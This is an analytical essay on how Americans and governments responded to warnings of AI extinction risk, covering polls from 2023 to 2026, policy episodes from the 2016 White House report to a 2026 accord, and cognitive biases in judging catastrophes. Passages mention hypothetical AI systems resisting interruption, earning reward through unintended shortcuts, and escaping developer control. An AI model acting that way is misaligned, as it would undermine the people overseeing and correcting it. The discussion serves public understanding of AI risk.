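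Adding arguments to a question made much less difference. YouGov randomly asked each respondent one of three questions about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% for a plain version, 61% for a version that quoted the open letter, and 60% for one that quoted both the letter and its critics.

### A partisan gap opens

MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 American adults, conducted from 27 November to 3 December 2024, in which 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race. The question was close to YouGov's, so concern had probably fallen by several points since 2023, once the first excitement about ChatGPT had passed.

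By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity depended heavily on politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. Because conservatives were slightly more concerned in 2023, the gap must have come from something that happened in the next three years, not from a fixed trait that made them less receptive to the warning. AI systems became far more capable in those years, but conservatives as a group became no more concerned.

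In the second poll of 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Among frequent users of AI tools, 63% were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. By contrast, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that people who used AI a lot worried about it less in a 2026 survey from Chapman University in California. The Chapman survey covered fears about AI more broadly, so the two results do not strictly conflict. The users had also changed, from mostly people curious enough to try a new product in April 2023 to a group that included much of the workforce three years later.

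### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about extinction again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Public First, a British polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults for the news organisation POLITICO from 13 to 15 September. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17% called this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

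News outlets simplified the result. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), presented a judgement about risk as fear. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was more accurate, but the line beneath it described about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk", when 37% had chosen something stronger.

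Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a total of 73%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that autumn found that 62% of voters thought AI could endanger humanity, about the same as in August 2025. In the same poll, 57% said the administration did not take the risks seriously enough.

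The lowest figure came from a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October. They asked how great the risk was of several possible consequences of the growth of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's account, reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. More people saw a high risk of each of the other consequences: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater economic inequality. Some 40% of Democrats called the risk of extinction high, compared with 24% of Republicans.

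All of these figures can be right, because the polls asked different questions. A respondent who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity would tell Quinnipiac she is "somewhat" concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival, because even that chance worries her. She would also tell Reuters that AI could endanger humanity, since 5% is not zero. But she would not rate the risk of extinction as high when ABC asked, especially just after thinking about hackers and layoffs. The same opinion would put her in the 73% and the 62% but not the 33%.

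The polls agree much better when only the more alarmed answers count.

| Poll, 2026 | Adults polled | More alarmed answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for POLITICO, 13–15 September | 2,064 | Destruction of humanity "almost certain" or a "significant" risk | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 | "Very concerned" about human survival | 38% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |

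A little over a third of Americans were seriously alarmed, and roughly another third gave a milder answer, such as "somewhat concerned". The large majorities reported in headlines depend on that second group. They had not rejected the warning, but they may have meant little more than that it might be true.

Questions about whether the catastrophe is *likely* produce less consistent answers. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In another poll, in the early summer of 2026, only 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Americans had no obvious reason to become less worried in between. Part of the difference may come from comparing all adults with registered voters, and part from the wording, since to some people AI could "destroy humanity" by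 ruining civilisation without killing everybody. Because the answers to two such similar questions can differ by 26 points, a small change from one pollster to the next isn't evidence of a trend.

SmarterArticles claims that the warnings of September 2026 "did move the numbers". It cites no earlier Public First poll with the same question, so its evidence cannot show a rise. The available comparisons suggest that opinion was stable over the preceding months. The Reuters/Ipsos figure had hardly changed in a year. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from the March result.

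### Fear of AI and fear of the people who use it

Scientists since Wiener had been warning about machines that escape human control, but much of the public's concern was about people misusing AI. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to make a plague can truthfully say that AI threatens human survival while believing that a machine would never act against its owner.

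Quinnipiac made people choose between two fears, and a person can have both, so more than a third of Americans may have worried about losing control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

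### Agreement without priority

Respondents can agree with a statement about AI without caring much about the issue, so pollsters have to measure salience, meaning how much an issue occupies people and affects their choices, separately. The clearest comparison is in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Lakshya Jain directs political data at the online magazine *The Argument*, which polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. This was the poll in which 27% thought extinction likely. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high.

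Only about 2% of voters both expected AI to end humanity and ranked it among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected AI to end humanity therefore considered two other issues more important. That leaves about 4% of voters who ranked AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, so most of those who ranked it that high must have had other reasons, such as jobs. "Don't care" in the title is too strong, because a voter who put AI third, after the cost of food and her mother's medical treatment, would count among the 25%.

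Salience also depends on the question. From 8 to 12 October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote, and 35% named AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That is almost six times Jain's 6%. September's news may have contributed, but respondents could also name far more issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Together with AI's 35%, these shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues. AI scored low on both measures compared with the other issues.

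It did no better in the last polls before the midterm elections of 3 November. The economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in a Gallup survey (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*).

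AI did affect the elections, through opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not their most crucial issue, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Earlier in the year, CBS had found that people objected mainly because of the effects on the environment and resources. General unease about AI probably contributed too, since people who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to be opposed. But a data centre is a local building that a council can refuse, and people can oppose one without having any view about superintelligence.

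Surveys that rank worries also put the nearer harms of AI first. Marketplace reports that in the Chapman survey, conducted in spring 2026, AI harming the political process was Americans' third-greatest fear, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy was their seventh. Fears about AI had never reached the top ten before. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, similarly connect the continuing rise in concern among the young to job loss. When YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

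An open question is a stricter test because it suggests no answers. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 29% named the government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation. Answers can change very quickly. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) notes that 46% of Americans named terrorism in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and less than 1% did in August 2026. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed *The Argument*'s poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI salient too.

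Another Gallup survey, in March 2026, asked Americans how much they worried about sixteen issues, which did not include AI. Respondents could only rate the issues Gallup listed, so AI's absence reflects Gallup's judgement of what mattered, which is weaker evidence than an answer from the public. The SmarterArticles essay draws a stronger conclusion, taking the absence to mean that Americans did not volunteer AI as a concern.

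The broadest evidence from other countries concerns priorities. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, people most often named the economy, work, governance and safety. Gallup questioned about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The survey therefore came before the warnings of 2026, and it did not measure whether people believed AI could cause extinction. Behaviour in Britain suggests a similar lack of urgency. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through London to the offices of AI companies, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest yet about AI safety. That is a small number for a city of nine million, though few people march for any cause.

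### Which form of dismissal fits

The polls best fit the explanation that the public gave the danger low priority. Only a minority of Americans rejected the danger outright by 2023, when one in ten called extinction by AI impossible, and in September 2026 just 11% told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned at all. Multiple-choice surveys cannot detect ridicule. It is harder to rule out that people thought the danger was far off, because most pollsters did not ask when the catastrophe might come. YouGov did ask in 2023 about human extinction from any cause, and 51% thought it at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but only 18% within ten. Many people who said they were concerned may have expected the catastrophe to come after their own deaths.

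The danger's low priority affected people's votes more than the policies they wanted. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The same has been true of climate change. Another commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* cited a survey in which over half of young people thought humanity was doomed by climate change, but noted that support for Europe's green parties hadn't surged.

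An issue can also rank low in a poll about voting because voters see nobody to vote for on it. The Los Angeles Times reports that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, so well over half saw no difference between them. AI could not decide those people's votes, however much it frightened them. The newspaper interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. He worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know," he said.

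## What governments did with the warnings

Voters who feel they cannot control AI, as Theusch did, depend on presidents, governors and ministers. Some of these officials heard the warning in detail years before most of the public. Few said it was false, and most accepted at least part of it but gave a reason for doing something else first.

### The White House in 2016 and 2023

In June 2016 the Obama administration held a workshop in Pittsburgh on the safety and control of AI and asked the public for information about the technology's risks and benefits. It received 161 responses, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of the responses that discussed advanced AI.

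Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research problems, including how to build a system that has no incentive to resist interruption and how to stop a system from earning its reward through an unintended shortcut. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that machine-learning researchers often build something first and then see what happens, and that nobody should develop a superintelligent machine that way. Even a respondent from Boeing thought human-level AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

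The AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, but it also asked for money for safety engineering. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become conscious, although the warning does not depend on machines being conscious. The Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

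The White House published its own report that October, and its view was closer to that of the sceptics. A committee of officials concluded that distant worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". They expected human-level AI to be at least decades away, and noted that forecasters had been too optimistic before. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The committee also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it should deal with current problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on the longer-term ones.

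Officials could fund research without deciding who was right about superintelligence, since Bostrom and the AAAI both wanted the money. But they would have to decide before limiting the size of AI models or signing a treaty with China, because such measures are expensive and make sense only if the danger is real. By choosing policies that suited both sides, the committee ruled these measures out without arguing against them. In 2016 this probably did little harm, since nobody had a system anywhere near dangerous enough to limit.

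The committee also asked how anyone would know when to stop waiting, which Ng and the AI100 panel had not done. Researchers at its workshops suggested watching for a single system that could handle a broad range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot able to do all the housework, or for learning that carried over from one problem to new ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, the White House set up a subcommittee to monitor such milestones. By 2023 no robot could do all the housework, but a single language model could write, translate and program, so the milestones had been at least partly met.

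President Obama took a similar position in an interview with *Wired*, in which he also joked about keeping somebody close to the power cord. He saw some sense in looking for signs of human-level AI, but said that if it was three or five decades away, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out. He was putting off the problem on the condition that somebody kept watch and then acted.

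On 30 March 2023, a day after the press reported an open letter calling for a pause on some AI development, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre laughed, and Asher (2023) made her laughter the focus of *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*.

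Jean-Pierre did laugh, but the official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), makes the exchange look less like contempt for the warning. Doocy had phrased his question as a joke, the reporters laughed before she answered, and her first remark was about his delivery. When he asked whether the prediction was as crazy as it sounded, she said there was "a comprehensive process in place". She repeated this twice, added that the administration was taking it very seriously, and thanked him for the drama. The question just before Doocy's was about baseball, and most of the briefing concerned other subjects, including Russia's recent arrest of an American journalist and a school shooting in Nashville three days earlier.

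Despite the laughter, President Biden signed an executive order seven months later requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

### Bletchley and Sacramento

Two days after Biden's order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The governments attending had been warned that May, when hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

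Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint declaration, according to a UK Government press release (2023). They accepted that the most advanced AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", as ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also acknowledged that problems could arise from unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A contributor to *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the wording a B+, noting that it did not go as far as mentioning AI takeover or the death of everybody, and hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

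The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. The signatories promised to work together but accepted no binding limits, on the grounds that deepening their understanding of the risks was especially urgent. They believed enough of the warning to pay for research into it, and Britain acted on this. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament describes a new AI Safety Institute to test models and an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and says that Britain had encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies.

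California's legislature went further and passed a bill with binding rules, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill, from state senator Scott Wiener, aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 calculations to train (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Developers would have had to be able to turn their models off and to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if the models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*).

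Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to the way the bill picked out dangerous systems. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even if people used them only for the most basic functions. He wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and took account of where and how people used a system. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and began the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

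His objections make sense for many harms. A small program that decides who gets a hospital bed can hurt people, while a large one that writes birthday cards probably won't. The objections apply less well to the warning about superintelligence, which concerns what a system can do, whatever job its owner has given it. A model that could escape its developer's control would still have that ability while writing birthday cards, and in 2024 it would almost certainly have been one of the largest.

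The demand for evidence is harder to judge. If Newsom meant evidence from past catastrophes, he was contradicting his own statement about not waiting for one. But he may have meant evidence from tests, which can show what a model can do before it causes any damage. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that the veto was a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly.

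Exactly a year after his 2024 veto, Newsom signed a milder law by the same senator. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He seems to have meant what he wrote in 2024, that safety protocols were necessary but the vetoed bill was the wrong way to get them, though people often cite the veto as an example of a politician ignoring the danger.

### Vance in Paris

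By the time governments met in Paris in February 2025, the United States had a new administration. Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that he wanted to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the focus of an earlier summit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). The United States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed a joint statement (Associated Press, 2025), although it had signed the one at Bletchley fifteen months earlier.

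Vance gave several reasons in his speech, according to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), a tidied copy posted online. He thought that AI could be as important as the steam engine and that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and military intelligence. He also suspected the motives of large companies that asked for safety rules, since rules that a rich company can afford may ruin its smaller competitors. Officials are right to consider such motives when a warning comes from firms they might regulate. But self-interest would explain why the companies asked for rules without settling whether the danger exists.

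Vance's speech never mentioned superintelligence or loss of control. He did say that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", a line that Hodges (2025) quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Three months later he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and may lose control of the result. In the newsletter *AI #117*, thezvi noted with surprise that Vance had talked about reading it. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. By then, he was at least treating the danger as possible and giving a reason for the United States not to act on it alone.

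### The warnings of 2026

In 2026 much of the pressure on governments came from inside the AI companies. Employees wrote a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

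A developer that slows down by itself may just lose customers to one that doesn't, and competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei's essay was therefore partly a request to governments.

President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Axios reported his other answer in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Yet within weeks his administration had taken several steps that did not fit that description. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The council can do little that the United States or China opposes, but those two governments were already talking. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel to communicate about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called an AI dialogue. Another exchange was due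 by November.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise them. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

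Trump may have changed his mind in those weeks, or he may have been calling only the most extreme predictions a "hoax". He may also have wanted to reassure voters before the midterm elections, since most Americans supported independent safety standards for AI. In any of these cases, he gave up very little through the accord. He kept promising never to "stifle" AI, and a company that broke its commitments would face no legal penalty.

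### Why governments neglect rare catastrophes

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener offers a general explanation for why officials often do little about a danger they believe in. An example of the more familiar tragedy of the commons is a fishery where every crew takes as much as it can and the fish run out. Because this happens often, people can learn from it. A village that sees its neighbour's fishery collapse can agree on quotas in time to save its own. Nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that is extremely rare or leaves no survivors, and Wiener calls the neglect of such risks the tragedy of the uncommons.

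Two of the causes he identifies are psychological. People have no memorable example to think of, and their concern does not keep pace with the number of possible victims. The third, which he calls underdeterrence, is legal and political. Courts and voters mostly punish people after something has gone wrong. A mayor may repair a cracked bridge because she could lose her job if it falls. But if a catastrophe killed everyone, no judges or voters would be left to punish those responsible.

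A law that lets the state sue only after the damage is done cannot punish anyone for a disaster that kills everyone. SB 1047 would have partly avoided this weakness by letting California hold a developer liable for an imminent threat to public safety as well as for actual harm. Before any harm occurred, developers would also have needed a safety plan and the ability to turn a model off.

Short terms of office reduce the incentive further. The 2016 White House report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. When the report came out, 2040 was six presidential terms away and Obama had three months left in office. A successor can also undo an official's work, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office.

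A politician who prevents a disaster may get no credit. Governments and companies spent enormous sums before 1 January 2000 fixing computers that could not handle the new date. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. They may have been right, since some countries that spent little also had few problems, but the lack of failures didn't show whether the repairs had been necessary. Anyone who slows down AI faces the same difficulty. If no catastrophe follows, the delay may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger, and either way people will notice only that products arrived late.

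Officials must also choose among advisers who contradict one another. In September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, told policymakers that theories of superintelligence rested on several questionable assumptions. One was that AI would keep improving as developers added data and computing power, even though many earlier trends in the field had soon ended. AI has kept improving this way for three more years, but a minister in 2023 could not have known that it would. When respectable experts disagree, it is much easier for a minister to set up a research institute than to impose a ban.

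### Putting other aims first

An official can believe the warnings and still have good reasons to put something else first. Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. All three are legitimate. Delay also harms people if AI would have found a treatment for their disease. Jonathan Wiener, who favours precaution against catastrophes that nobody can learn from, warns that guarding against one can make another more likely.

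Rivalry with China is the most serious of these considerations. Suppose an official thinks that a one-year pause in the United States would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 9%, but would raise the chance that China takes the lead from 30% to 40%. The second change is ten times as large as the first, so the pause makes sense only if losing control would be more than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Most people would say that human extinction is far worse than that. But if the pause cut the risk of losing control by only a tenth of a percentage point, losing control would have to be more than a hundred times as bad. And if Chinese developers were less careful than American ones, an American pause could even increase the risk of losing control, so officials who feared superintelligence more would have a stronger reason not to pause.

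The official's case depends on what China would do, which is uncertain. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of Ross Douthat's podcast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says it is hard to call the situation a race, because the two countries have very different goals for AI. If he is right, a pause would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than Vance feared. And if both countries slowed down together, neither would give up its position. An official who gives China as the reason for not acting alone should therefore be especially keen on an agreement with China, and the dialogue of September 2026 was at least a first step towards one.

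Reporting dangerous incidents, or letting outsiders test a model, slows a company down very little, so support for these measures helps to show whether an official believes the warnings. An official who takes the danger seriously but fears falling behind should still want them, and want them to be enforceable, while one who considers the danger imaginary has no reason to bother. Newsom signed a law that requires incident reports. Trump obtained a promise of outside auditors and left it to the companies to keep it.

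## First explanation: people misjudge catastrophes that have never happened

Jonathan Wiener attributes officials' neglect of rare disasters partly to errors of judgement. Scientists and voters have the same kind of mind as officials, so they can make the same errors. If these errors are strong enough, people could ignore a warning about superintelligence without a selfish motive or a good argument.

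The fullest case for this explanation is *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) by Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder whom Doocy quoted at the White House. It draws on research into heuristics and biases, a field that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman led from the early 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer quickly, and a bias is a consistent error that the shortcut causes. For example, most people wrongly think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park".

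Many findings in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, so Andrew Critch, who had written to the White House about superintelligence in 2016, drew up a list of biases that had reproduced well. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, Critch says he wrote the list in 2018 for a research agenda on existential safety, but a prospective co-author asked him to remove it because AI academics would not know enough cognitive science.

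Critch's list mostly concerns people who build AI. One entry is the illusion of control, an unjustified confidence in one's own chance of success. A 1996 review examined this effect across 53 experiments. A team that has corrected every earlier system may expect to correct the next one for that reason alone. Another entry is the mere-exposure effect, by which people come to like whatever they see often. Developers may therefore grow fond of a system and trust it too much. The usual explanation for why everyone else ignored the warning relies on availability, scope neglect, inaction in groups and misjudged growth. Of these, only scope neglect is on Critch's list, though he did not claim it was complete.

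### Floods and films

The availability heuristic is judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky's main evidence that it affects how people judge disasters comes from floods. People who live on flood plains often refuse insurance even when subsidies bring its price far below the damage they should expect. Robert Kates, who studied them in 1962, called them "very much prisoners of their experience". They didn't worry about floods worse than the worst one they had recently lived through. Dams stopped the small floods, so people took fewer precautions, and the rare large floods could then do so much damage that the yearly average went up.

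People have no memory of human extinction to draw on. A volcanic eruption about 75,000 years ago may have come close to causing it, but that was long before writing. People do remember AI failures, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, which somebody usually noticed and corrected. If people who have seen only small floods don't expect much larger ones, a long run of repairable AI failures could likewise make people feel safer about one that nobody could repair.

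The flood evidence has held up fairly well. In 2014 the economist Justin Gallagher found that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a local flood, and that the number of policies then gradually fell back to its old level. But householders may also skip insurance because they are short of money or expect the government to help. Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence about AI, and wrote that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk.

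The availability heuristic can also make people exaggerate a danger. When Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many deaths various causes produced, they greatly overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study found that the errors closely matched how often newspapers reported each cause. No AI takeover has ever happened, but films have made one easy to picture, so people who judge by ease of recall might greatly overestimate its likelihood.

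Stories can have the same effect through the conjunction fallacy, which also appeared in YouGov's poll on extinction. At a congress on forecasting, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave significantly higher estimates, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. A detailed account of an AI that escapes, copies itself and builds a virus may likewise seem more believable than the bare claim that AI will kill everyone, even though each added detail makes the account less likely.

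Yudkowsky's answer to this problem was that films prepare people for the wrong disaster, because reporters who bring up *The Terminator* know it is fiction but use it like a historical precedent. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide for campaigners, adds that the machine in a film usually makes a foolish mistake and the hero wins. A listener with these films in mind may laugh at a warning about software that pursues a badly stated goal, because they picture a robot with red eyes.

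This probably happens to some people. But if the same film can frighten one viewer and make another scornful, the availability heuristic does not predict how people will respond to a warning. Theusch, the truck driver from Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* because he was worried. To show that films cause dismissal, researchers would have to remind one group of the film and not another, then compare how seriously each group took the warning.

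People also misjudge combined probabilities. They tend to overestimate the chance that every step of a plan will succeed. If a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has only a 48% chance. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will go wrong, which is 52% for seven independent things with a 10% chance each. Someone may therefore overrate the warning about AI if they hear it as a chain of premises, and underrate it if they hear it as several separate routes to disaster.

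### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets. One group heard that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88. If the people who heard about 200,000 birds had valued each one as highly as those who heard about 2,000, they would have offered $8,000. Kahneman's explanation was that everybody pictured one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and based their offer on that picture.

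People are only slightly more responsive to the size of a risk when human lives are at stake. When Carson and Mitchell raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold.

PauseAI points out that a 1% chance of superintelligence killing all 8 billion people deserves as much weight as the certain death of 80 million, which is more than died in the Second World War. People who must picture a catastrophe to worry about it will not feel concern in proportion to that number. This could explain why the most common response in the American polls was to accept that AI might kill everyone but rank that risk below the cost of living.

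Researchers have found scope neglect many times, though its size varies. Richard Carson, whose work Critch cites, argued in 1997 that people usually offer more money for more of a good when the survey is well designed. Critch notes that scope neglect can make people overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, since a person who ignores the numbers may be as alarmed by a small danger as by a large one.

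### Why extinction does not seem uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber ran some of the experiments that Yudkowsky had found missing and reported them in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, with three possible outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. Going from no catastrophe to 80% adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%. But Parfit thought the second change was much worse, because survivors could rebuild after losing 80% of people, while the deaths of the last 20% would end humanity's future.

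Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 British adults, split into five groups, which change was worse. The first group got the plain question. In the second group's version the catastrophe struck zebras, and in the third's it left people unable to have children instead of killing them. The researchers reminded the fourth group that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and told the fifth that this future would be free of war and better than today in every way. They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

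| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

People evidently focused on the victims and did not think about the centuries afterwards until prompted. Most of the pattern held in both countries, but the sterilisation result in the American sample was too weak to rule out chance.

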